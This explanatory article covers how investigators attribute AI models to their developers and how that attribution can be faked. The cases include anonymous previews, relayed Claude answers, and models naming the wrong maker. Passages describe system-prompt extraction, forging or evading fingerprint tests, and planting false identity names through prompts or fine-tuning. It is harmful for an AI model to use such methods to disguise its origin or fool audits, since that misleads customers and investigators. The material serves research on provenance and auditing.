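# False flags and deliberate misattribution of AI models to other developers

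## How investigators connect a model with its maker

Attributing an AI model means judging from evidence who trained it. Most models don't need this, because their developers put their names on them. Attribution matters when a model appears without a name, or when someone has a motive to attach the wrong one. A company may pass off a rival's model as its own, or it may create a false flag by making its own model look like a rival's. Investigators use much the same clues in both cases, and how much a clue proves depends on how it came about.

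### What a model consists of

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The model computes the probability of each token on the list coming next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process.

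Model weights normally come with a few small files. One holds the tokenizer, and another holds the chat template, a text pattern that adds markers to a conversation before the model reads it, showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Configuration files record the design, such as the number of layers and the size of the token list. Software needs all of these files to run the weights properly. They are also readable, and anyone can copy them in seconds.

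A model's weights come from two stages of training that require very different amounts of computation. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge and varied body of text, which gives it general knowledge and command of language. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, estimate that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which adapts the base model to a task or gives it the manner of a chat assistant. According to Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, fine-tuning typically takes orders of magnitude less computation than training a model from scratch.

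Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, yet it can change a model's name for itself, its tone and its refusals, so those traits are poor evidence of who pretrained the model. Two models share a lineage when one was made from the other's weights by further training, merging or pruning. Lineage doesn't always settle authorship, since a fine-tuned model in effect has two makers, one who pretrained it and one who fine-tuned it.

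### Distillation, fingerprints and watermarks

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so it is not descended from the teacher, though it may well reproduce some of the teacher's behavior. The student's developer needs only the teacher's answers, and sometimes only a few. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems.

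A fingerprint is a measurable trait by which an investigator can recognise a model or its descendants. Some fingerprints are by-products of training, while others are inserted on purpose by the model's owner. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on secret pairs of keys and responses before its owner shares the weights. In their example, the key is a question about the official language of Germany, and the marked model answers "Deutsch" where an ordinary one would answer "German". An owner who finds many of these unusual responses in someone else's service has good grounds to suspect that it uses their model or a descendant of it.

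A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's outputs that the holder of a key can detect. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known scheme, in which the system favours a secretly chosen subset of tokens as it writes, and the key holder later counts how often those tokens appear in a text.

Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Liu and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for natural traits and call anything inserted a watermark, which would make the "Deutsch" trick a watermark. *iSeal* (2025), a paper on proving ownership, uses "watermark" for marks in a model's output and "fingerprint" for marks in the model itself. This second distinction is more useful for attribution, because a marked text and a marked model raise different questions.

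An investigator's findings also depend on their access to the model. White-box access allows them to inspect its weights and inner workings, while black-box access only allows them to send queries and read the replies. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) highlights an intermediate, grey-box case, where a service also reveals the probability of each token it produces. White-box evidence is much more reliable because, as *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains, outputs vary from one run to the next while the weights stay the same.

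### Occasions for asking who made a model

Sometimes weights leak or appear anonymously, as happened in 2024 with a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The investigator then has the weights, tokenizer, template and configuration, but no trustworthy account of where they came from.

An anonymous preview offers investigators much less evidence, as Ox Alpha showed. This free model appeared on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many different models. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing attributed it to a third-party provider that had chosen to stay anonymous. Three days later, no company had acknowledged building it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). In *Хто стоїть за новою ШІ «стелс-моделлю» Ox Alpha*, Сизов (2026) collected conflicting guesses for a Ukrainian news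 site. Some people named the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and others Microsoft. One Reddit post insisted that the model could not be Chinese, while another was highly confident that it was. On 26 August Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was a preview of its GLM-5.3-Flash, as ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Confirms Ox Alpha as Its GLM-5.3-Flash Model* (2026) reported. The company also published the weights, TechNode noted, so anyone who had kept Ox Alpha's answers could now compare them with those of GLM-5.3-Flash.

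Sometimes a service names its model, but users doubt the name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Large models are expensive to run, which gives providers a motive. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, so some published findings about a named model may describe a different one.

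The investigator here has only black-box access, but can send the same queries to the official service and compare the answers, response times and token counts. The question is also narrower, since it is only whether the service runs the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) distinguishes this from establishing a model's origin, and points out that a failed check doesn't identify the model that is really running. Zhang and colleagues don't treat a difference in quality or speed alone as evidence of substitution. They report such evidence only where a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they hold that even a match supports an identification without proving it.

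A confirmed model substitution does not prove dishonesty. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as causes alongside misrepresentation. It also describes "dilution", in which a service swaps the model for only a fraction of requests, so a handful of test queries could all reach the genuine model.

The hardest case is a government that suspects another state or a company of an undeclared training run, because there may be no model to query. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. Without a model, investigators have to rely on physical and human evidence, such as chip purchases, data centres and the movements of specialist staff. This evidence makes pretraining at the scale of the leading laboratories hard to hide, but fine-tuning or distilling an existing model leaves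 a far smaller trace. If a model from the suspected run does surface, the government is in much the same position as anyone holding leaked weights, except that the maker may have expected the discovery and prepared for it.

### The layers of evidence

Clues to a model's maker can be sorted by how deep into the model an investigator has to go. The most superficial is the model's description of itself, which is the easiest evidence to collect but which the operator of a service can alter with a sentence. DEJAN, a search-marketing firm, got Ox Alpha to disclose its system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator places before every conversation. DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM* reproduces the prompt, which instructed the model to call itself "ox-alpha", the work of "an undisclosed organization", and to claim no other identity. Its answers about its maker therefore reflected an instruction and gave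 no information about its training. An earlier anonymous model, Hunter Alpha, gave reporters more detail. It described itself as "a Chinese AI model primarily trained in Chinese", according to a Reuters story that appears in LexisNexis' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, but that description would fit models from quite a few companies.

Investigators can also examine how the model's files are built. Some of this can be detected without access to the files. Different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and services that charge by the token usually report the count. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* lists matching token counts among the early signs that pointed to Zhipu, along with the model's handling of video. Once the files are public, an expert can read the whole design from them. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka found 34 layers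 with an attention mechanism in the style of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 11 layers with techniques familiar from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it.) Someone who didn't already know the maker might have suspected Zhipu, Moonshot or DeepSeek. Developers publish their designs and competitors adopt them, so a shared design is weak evidence that two models have a common origin.

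Investigators also compare models' behaviour, including their style, their mistakes, and the kind of near-identical answers that helped link Ox Alpha with Zhipu's earlier models. Researchers have developed formal tests for such similarities. Nikolić and colleagues send the same set of short, random prompts to a suspect model and its possible parent, then measure how often the first tokens of their replies match. Because unrelated models with similar training data also match fairly often, the researchers compare the suspect with a group of unrelated control models too. They infer descent only when the suspect matches the supposed parent more often than it matches any control, by a margin too large for chance.

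*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses errors to test whether one model descends from another. The method uses multiple-choice questions to which the source model consistently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model rarely does. An unusual mistake that two models share is much stronger evidence of descent than a shared correct answer. The method is named after a similar one that scholars of old manuscripts use to reconstruct family trees of texts from inherited variants.

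The deepest evidence comes from a model's weights. Liu and colleagues describe methods that compare statistics of the weights layer by layer, or compute quantities that stay the same when someone merely reorders the weights. Other methods feed identical text to two models and compare their internal activity. Such evidence bears most directly on the expensive stage of training. Comparing weights will typically miss distillation, though, because the student model has weights of its own. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which a developer under suspicion may have legitimate reasons to refuse. *iSeal* warns that free access to weights would let adversaries steal them and falsely claim ownership.

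Investigators also use evidence from outside the model. The company that runs a teacher model has logs of who sent it which queries. When Anthropic accused the Chinese firm Xiaomi of distilling its Claude models, Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026) gave a figure of 400,000 queries, which no outsider could have counted. Hardware also narrows the list of possible makers, since few companies could promise the 100 trillion tokens a day that the coding tool OpenCode advertised for Ox Alpha. After the confirmation, All About Industries reported that the traffic had run on more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

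Codenames and employees' posts are weaker evidence. Zhipu had a record of testing unreleased models under "Alpha" codenames, and Hugging Face's *GLM-5* recounts the appearance of an unattributed "Pony Alpha" in February 2026 as part of that Zhipu model's backstory. But any company can choose such a codename. DEJAN recalls that vague posts by several Google employees led many people to think Ox Alpha was one of Google's Gemini models. Although evidence from outside the model can mislead, nobody can change it by editing the model.

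### Methods built to catch copying

Most of the formal tests come out of disputes over intellectual property. Nikolić and colleagues introduce theirs with a story in which a startup downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have pretrained it from scratch. If a test finds a resemblance between the two models, the result gets much of its persuasive force from the fact that the startup had every reason to remove that resemblance.

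The researchers also assume a fairly passive opponent. Nikolić and colleagues mainly evaluate their test against a "non-adaptive adversary", someone who doesn't know how the tester works and so can't tailor the model to escape detection. Zhang and colleagues, in *Stemma*, likewise assume that nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade their questions. Both caveats are about hiding a resemblance, whereas the maker of a false flag wants the test to come out positive. Control models help to rule out a coincidental resemblance, but not one that someone created deliberately.

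Researchers have begun to treat forgery as a separate problem from removal. Liu and colleagues say a removal attack succeeds when the test rejects a true claim about a model's origin, and a forgery succeeds when the test accepts a false one. The success rate of forgery is therefore the test's false-positive rate on models built to fool it, which may be far higher than its rate on other models. *iSeal* argues that natural fingerprints offer no resistance to forgery, because anyone with access to a model can extract them and claim the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method designed to be less vulnerable to false claims than earlier fingerprints. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites work in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool a fingerprint audit.

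Much of this work is still designed to address greedy owners or dishonest resellers. Investigators are less familiar with developers who train a model and want a specific competitor to be blamed for it. A test's accuracy on undisguised models does not show its error rate in such cases.

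## False flags, passing off, false accusations and honest confusion

People can be wrong about who made a model even when nobody has lied. A lie may concern the liar's own model, another company's model, or a competitor's reputation. Investigators need different evidence in each of these cases, so it helps to name them separately.

| Term | What happens | Who gets the wrong idea, and about whom | Intent |
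|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous release | A developer offers a model and withholds its own name. | Possibly observers, who may guess the wrong developer. | To stay unnamed. |
| False flag | A developer deliberately makes its model look like the work of a particular other developer. | Investigators or the public, about the developer whose traits the model displays. | To have them name the wrong developer. |
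| Passing off | A company presents another developer's model, or its answers, as its own. | Customers, about the company that is serving them. | To gain credit, money or data from someone else's work. |
| False accusation | Someone claims that an independent model derives from another, knowing that it doesn't. | Courts, customers or the public, about the accused developer. | To damage the accused. |
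| Honest confusion | A model carries a rival's traces that nobody meant as a disguise. | Observers, about the rival. | No intent to mislead. |

False flags and passing off are easy to mix up, because both put the wrong name on a model. In a false flag, a developer disowns its work and gives it to somebody else. In passing off, a company claims work that somebody else did. (Lawyers may find the second term confusing. In trademark law, passing off usually means selling your own goods under another trader's name, and the practice described here is "reverse" passing off.)

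A false accusation requires the accuser to know that the charge is untrue, but it doesn't require anyone to tamper with a model. Someone who misreads an ambiguous test has only made a mistake. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that US officials have accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an American model to build its Kimi K3, and that researchers saw no evidence for the charge. Even if those researchers are right, the officials made a false accusation only if they knew the charge was untrue.

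Honest confusion is "honest" only in the sense that nobody disguised the model. A developer might use stolen credit cards to collect a rival's answers, train on them in breach of contract, and end up with a model that, like Kimi K3, sometimes calls itself Claude. That developer has behaved badly, but it probably didn't want anyone to notice the resemblance.

### Claude's answers under other companies' names

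In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over one ten-day period, the vast majority to Opus, one of the more expensive Claude models. The requests came through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic describes as fraudulent, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic doesn't support access from China, so the accounts also hid from Anthropic who was sending the requests.

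Some of the requests suggest that the users didn't know their data was going to an American company. One user, whom Anthropic assesses as probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another user, an engineer working on a system for a large state-owned enterprise, exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies.

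Still, Anthropic concedes that it doesn't know whether Moonshot notified its customers. Many services legitimately use other companies' models in the background, and a customer who has agreed to that has less reason to complain. If Moonshot gave clear notice, the case would be a much weaker example of passing off, although the fraudulent accounts would still be a problem.

DeepSeek allegedly did something similar for a narrower group. Programmers often reach a model through a separate coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or the independent OpenCode, which can send requests to models from different developers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek identified requests from such tools and relayed those of selected users to Opus. One of these users was an IT operator handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence, and the relayed requests contained live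 credentials for a government database.

Both companies also allegedly kept relayed exchanges and used them to train their own models. According to *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story in Internazionale, they routed live customer conversations through Claude, whereas other distillers ran queries in bulk. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Those totals measure distillation, not how many of Claude's answers customers saw. The relevant figure for passing off is the almost 300,000, which covers only Moonshot and only ten days.

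Anthropic says that Xiaomi, too, fed conversations between its users and its own models into Claude to produce training data. But the investigation gave no indication that Xiaomi's users received Claude's replies, so on this account Xiaomi distilled Claude without passing it off as its own model.

Neither of the two companies accused of relaying has offered a rebuttal. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek didn't answer an inquiry sent outside business hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, an article for a Taiwanese news site. China's Commerce Ministry said American accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, as Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026) reported. However, the ministry was answering the US government, and 林 dates its rebuttal to before Anthropic's publication, so it doesn't address the relaying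 of customers' requests.

Chinese regulators appear to have taken the allegations seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of the matter who say China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, reports that the regulator summoned all seven Chinese firms Anthropic had named, then concentrated on these two. Officials had questioned staff at both companies. As of 22 September, they had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

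The reported inquiry mainly concerns Chinese users' data reaching an American company, rather than whose name was on the answers. It doesn't focus on Alibaba, to which Anthropic attributes by far the largest distillation campaign. An investigation doesn't establish what happened, but the regulator, unlike outside experts, has the power to question the people who ran the service.

Anthropic sells Claude and competes with the companies it accuses, which is a reason for caution about its claims. 林 also notes that Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models. Anthropic could count the requests in its own logs, but it takes some inference to link the accounts to Moonshot and to establish what appeared on a Moonshot customer's screen. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. Moonshot's server records could confirm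 or refute both inferences, but outsiders can't see them.

If the account is accurate, this was passing off and not a false flag, because Moonshot did not want anyone to think that Anthropic had made Kimi. It wanted customers to believe that Kimi was answering, and any recognisable trace of Claude would have threatened that belief.

The relay could nevertheless fool an investigator. If a researcher had queried Kimi during those ten days and some of the queries had gone to Claude, those answers would have carried genuine Claude fingerprints. The researcher might then have concluded that Kimi was built from Claude or trained on its outputs. In DeepSeek's case, a researcher using a coding tool and a colleague using the ordinary chat service could have tested two different models and reached opposite conclusions. When a company publishes its weights, researchers can avoid this problem by running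 the model on their own machines, but their results may not apply to the model behind the online service.

### A test model credited to the wrong laboratory

Hunter Alpha, the anonymous model that described itself to reporters as Chinese, appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026. The platform later labelled it a "stealth model", according to RTHK (2026). Many people thought it was DeepSeek V4, which developers were eagerly awaiting. The advertised specifications fitted that guess. Telecomlive's *Mystery AI model widely believed to be of DeepSeek V4 turns out* gives them as a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once) of a million tokens.

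The guess also had some technical support. One person quoted in a news story on the site of the Philippine broadcaster DZRH argued that a model's reasoning style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect its training. But Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, thought the model was probably not DeepSeek V4. He found that it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing systems and showed signs of a different architecture.

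Ozkul was right. About a week after the model appeared, Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an internal test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* adds that a former DeepSeek researcher, Luo Fuli, leads the team that built it. Her background may help explain why the model reminded people of DeepSeek, since researchers take their methods and preferences with them when they change jobs. But observers were also expecting a DeepSeek model, and rumoured specifications are poor evidence because any large laboratory might be aiming for the same ones.

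Xiaomi released the model anonymously, and people wrongly guessed that it came from DeepSeek. The published accounts give no sign that Xiaomi planted anything to suggest this. It stayed silent for several days while the speculation brought its model publicity. This may have been a little opportunistic, but a company that releases a model anonymously doesn't deceive people by failing to correct their guesses. The case would look different if Xiaomi had encouraged the rumour, or had chosen the specifications or the model's manner to start it.

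### A product with an unnamed base model

Cursor, an American company that makes a popular programming tool, launched its Composer 2 coding model in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer found an internal identifier referring to Kimi in Cursor's API responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed it for an explanation.

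Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model came from the base, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) reports him as saying a quarter of the pretraining. These quantities differ because Cursor also trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. On either version, Cursor did a great deal of work itself. It later published a paper on its method. According to the summary in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor took Kimi's open weights, continued pretraining on a large collection of code, and then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its coding tool.

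According to Particle.news, Moonshot's Kimi account said Cursor's use of its model was authorised through a commercial partnership that Fireworks AI had arranged. That permission settles whether Cursor wronged Moonshot, but not whether this was passing off, because customers could still have falsely believed that Cursor had built the whole model.

Composer 2 therefore falls near the edge of the definition. Cursor presented a model with two makers as its own, though it had done much of the work. It is unclear whether Cursor meant to mislead. It had a reason to emphasise its independence, since it competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, and The Decoder describes having its own model as a strategic necessity for the company. But its co-founder Aman Sanger quickly admitted that the launch announcement should have mentioned Kimi, and promised to be clearer about origins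 in future. "Undisclosed base model" describes the case fairly without assuming bad faith.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Some deceptions concern who runs a service rather than who made the model. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese developer MiniMax used a shell company to set up a service that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the exchanges for training. The shell company doesn't disclose its relationship to MiniMax. If customers do receive the models they ask for, they know who made them but are misled about who is reading their conversations. This deception is serious, but it fits none of the five categories.

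Model substitution is harder to classify. A shadow API that sells a cheap open model as GPT-5 resembles a false flag because it uses another developer's name. If the seller changes only the label, comparing the model with the genuine service has a good chance of exposing the fraud, because the model itself is undisguised. If the seller also alters the model to answer as GPT-5 would, it has built a false flag, even though it only wants the customer's money. If the substitute is a smaller OpenAI model, customers still attribute it to the right developer.

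Intentions can also change after training. A developer might train on a rival's answers only to improve its own model, notice that the result sounds like the rival, and later encourage investigators to blame the rival for something the model did. The resemblance began as honest confusion, but the developer is now lying about it. The weights are the same before and after the developer's intentions change, so no examination of the model could detect the change. Investigators would have to look for internal messages, witnesses, or features of the model that serve no purpose except to suggest the rival.

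The last kind of evidence calls for caution, because a developer may have kept an odd feature to save time or because nobody noticed it. For example, Cursor's API responses contained an identifier that pointed to Kimi and had no value to Cursor's customers, but it was there because Cursor's model was built on Kimi.

None of the companies in these cases is known to have built a model to frame another developer. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly hid another company's contribution, Cursor did not mention one, and Xiaomi did not give its name. These cases are weak evidence about how common false flags are, because a successful one would appear in the public record as an ordinary attribution to the wrong developer. The known cases came to light because a company examined its own traffic, someone found a leftover identifier, or the maker came forward. A careful forger would try to avoid being caught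 in the first two ways and would have no reason to come forward.

The same cases give investigators a reason not to start by assuming a plot. They show several ordinary ways one company's traits or name can turn up in another's product, including licensed weights, relayed answers and wishful guessing. Anyone who suspects a false flag has to explain why these don't account for the evidence.

### Why someone would want the wrong name on a model

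Legal risk is one motive for misattribution. A company that has used a model in breach of sanctions or a contract wants to hide the connection, and might instead credit a source it was allowed to use. For example, 林 points out that DeepSeek's terms for its R1 model permit others to train models on its outputs. A developer's statement that it trained on R1's outputs may be true but omit another teacher model.

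A reseller who passes off a cheap model as an expensive one just wants to keep the price difference, which can be large. The Decoder lists Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 per million output tokens, while *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* gives $2.50 for the standard version of Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2. The reseller has to satisfy customers, most of whom don't run forensic tests, and would prefer that nobody investigate.

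The relay cases reverse this trade, because customers who asked for a Chinese model allegedly got an expensive American one. Anthropic presents the collection of training data as a central purpose, though the better answers may also have pleased customers. The problems that real customers submit are useful to a company that wants to improve its coding model. So passing off can be a by-product of distillation, and an investigator who looks only for a profit on each sale could miss the reason for it.

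A false flag meant to discredit a rival needs publicity, so the false traits have to be noticeable and point to one company, and somebody has to draw attention to them. It's therefore worth asking who first reported a clue and how they found it, although a competitor with a motive may still be telling the truth. A false accusation could serve the same purpose without the expense of building a model, which is a reason to expect false accusations to be more common than false flags.

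By contrast, a developer hiding a secret training program would prefer that nobody ask about the model, and if somebody does, it may not care which other developer gets the blame. An anonymous release or an accidental resemblance to another developer's model could then be as useful as an elaborate forgery. Investigators don't have to believe the wrong attribution, as long as they can't rule it out.

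## What a model says about who made it

The quickest way to investigate a model's origin is to ask the model who made it. Its reply is an identity claim, meaning its own statement of its name or maker. A model has no record of its training to look up, so it answers this question as it answers any other, by producing the tokens that its instructions and training make most probable. People often treat a claim that names a rival company as a confession, but an investigator still has to find out why the model gave that name.

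### Where the name comes from

The system prompt usually has the most direct influence, as it did with Ox Alpha. An operator who sets a name there often does not intend to deceive. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on somebody else's model will probably want it to use the bank's name. A reseller might also switch models and forget to update the prompt, so the new model introduces itself as the old one.

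Hidden prompts are common enough to distort a survey that doesn't screen for them. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey from mid-2026, checked for them by sending very short messages such as "hi" and looking at how many tokens the service counted. If the count is much higher than the message and the chat template can explain, the provider has probably added instructions. Only 180 of 238 models on OpenRouter had at least one provider that passed this check.

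Without a system prompt, a model's answer about who made it depends on its training. Developers usually fine-tune on identity examples, short conversations where the assistant gives the right name. One open-source project has published its examples. In one, a user has read that the model comes from NVIDIA, and the assistant replies that the project trained it, with contributions from NVIDIA. In another, a user asks whether the training data contains outputs from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM.

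Such examples can easily leave gaps, since they may be mostly in one language or cover only the most obvious wordings. Some developers don't use them. A company that fine-tunes another developer's chat model may also inherit that developer's identity examples, and the model will still give the old name wherever the new training has too few examples.

The third influence is pretraining text, which now includes many chat logs and articles about chatbots. ChatGPT appears 62.8 million times in the pretraining data of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, while DeepSeek appears 65,831 times. A model that has learned to act as an AI assistant, but hasn't learned its own name, may well use the most familiar one. A commenter on *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, an earlier survey, pointed out that some models trained on text from before 2022 call themselves Siri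 or Alexa, though nobody takes this as evidence that their developers distilled Siri.

Anyone can use the same routes to plant a false name on purpose. A line in the system prompt takes almost no effort, and a batch of identity examples adds little work to fine-tuning. Removing a name is about as easy, at least from the answers to obvious questions. But a model can pick up a name from training data that doesn't contain the word. So a model that calls itself Claude may have been distilled from Claude even if the copier replaced "Claude" with its own model's name in the data. Some people overlook this when they argue that such a model probably wasn't distilled from Claude, since a competent copier would have made that replacement.

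### How often models name the wrong maker

Chatbots have named the wrong developer almost since they first appeared. When users asked Google's Bard in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it, Bard said yes, and it gave the same answer when they repeated the question in English. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it and gave users a link to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek denied that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT and attributed the resemblance to shared training data.

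*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes these incidents and reports the first systematic study of what it calls identity confusion. The researchers found it in seven of 27 models. To test whether the confused models were copies, they compared the statistical distributions of the models' outputs, which tend to be similar for versions of one model and different for unrelated models. Each confused model had a distinct distribution, so the researchers attributed the wrong names to hallucination.

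This is good evidence that the seven models weren't just someone else's models under new labels. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model can write differently from its teacher. Calling the answer a hallucination doesn't explain why the model gave that particular false name.

More recently, *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 commercially available models in January 2026 and found that 11 named a developer other than their own. OpenAI was the most common wrong answer, given by five models, while DeepSeek and Anthropic were each named by four (some models named more than one). Six of the 11 never named the right developer, however the researchers asked, and three corrected their answers when shown information about the service they were running on.

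Zheng and colleagues think the persistent cases reflect heavy contamination from other companies' models during training. That may be right for some of them. But Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, named DeepSeek in response to three kinds of question, OpenAI in response to a fourth and StepFun in response to a fifth, so an investigator who asked only once could have reported any of the three. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which doesn't match any well-known developer and is hard to explain as contamination from another company's model. TNG's Chimera model named DeepSeek, which was arguably half right because Chimera is built from DeepSeek's published weights.

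The two studies' rates, 26% and 27%, are close only by coincidence. Li and colleagues also count models that give the wrong version of their own name, such as GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3, whereas Zheng and colleagues count only models that name the wrong developer.

The number of questions also greatly affects whether a model ever misidentifies itself. *Some models don't identify with their official name* put 56 queries to each of 102 models, and says in one place that 36 of them named another model at least once and in another place that 38 did. *Who do LLMs self identify as* asked 190 models eight questions in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all the answers were wrong, and the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time. If a model errs in 0.3% of its answers and the errors are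 independent, it has a 62% chance of making at least one in 320. A screenshot of a single wrong answer is therefore very weak evidence of who made a model, since anyone patient enough could get one from most models on the market.

Which wrong names a model gives is more informative than the fact that it gives them. In the larger survey, 95% to 100% of the wrong names from Moonshot's Kimi K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time, but its answers were spread over more than a dozen identities, and no single name made up half of them. The Kimi models seem to have learned something specific about Claude, while Perceptron Mk1 seems not to have learned any name firmly. Its answers are poor grounds for accusing its developer of copying a dozen companies.

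### Claude calling itself DeepSeek

The simplest theory of identity claims is that a model names whichever model's outputs it was trained on. People have applied this theory to DeepSeek V3, which called itself ChatGPT, and to the Kimi models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 is harder to explain this way. In the smaller survey, it answered that it was ChatGPT, from OpenAI, when asked for its name in Chinese, but said DeepSeek when asked in Chinese which company had developed it.

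The larger survey found similar answers from Anthropic's models, including a claim in Chinese to be Alibaba's Qwen and one in Russian to be DeepSeek-V3. On the simple theory that such answers reveal distillation, Anthropic would have distilled models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and it would be unclear why the answers don't appear in English. Some commentators accused Anthropic of taking its Chinese training data from Chinese models. That isn't impossible, but the names don't show it. Much of the Chinese text on the web that sounds like an AI assistant comes from DeepSeek or Qwen, and a developer collects it by crawling the web, without querying either model. If Claude's identity training was mainly in English, the pretraining data would have more influence on its answers in Chinese.

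Other models show the same dependence on language. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when asked in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models gave none in Chinese but many in Korean, Russian and Spanish. Across all the models, English questions produced the fewest wrong names and Japanese questions the most. We would expect roughly this pattern if developers teach a model its name most thoroughly in the languages they care about most.

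Claude's answers don't rule out that the Kimi models were distilled from Claude. The Kimi models have often named Claude in English, and there is separate evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs. But anyone who treats Kimi's claim as proof of distillation has to explain why Claude's claim isn't, and any good explanation will rely on evidence other than the name.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

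In July 2026 two researchers asked seven models from Chinese and Western developers who they were, ten times each, with an empty system prompt. On 17 July, six of Kimi K3's answers gave its name as Kimi and four gave it as Claude. None of the other models' answers to this question gave a rival's name, although two of 14 answers from Zhipu's GLM 5.2 to less direct questions about its creator named OpenAI.

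Ten runs is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for a result of four in ten is about 17% to 69%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested K3 at around the same time with more samples and better controls. K3 named Claude in seven of 48 answers, or about 15%, while comparison models from the Qwen and GPT families never did in 48 answers each. All of these models were presumably trained on plenty of web text about Claude, so if such text were enough to produce the claim, the comparison models should have made it occasionally.

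However, most of K3's Claude answers came from a single phrasing of the question. This may explain why the two tests produced such different rates, and it means that neither rate is a fixed property of the model. Depending on whether testers used that phrasing, they could have thought K3 was badly confused or noticed nothing unusual.

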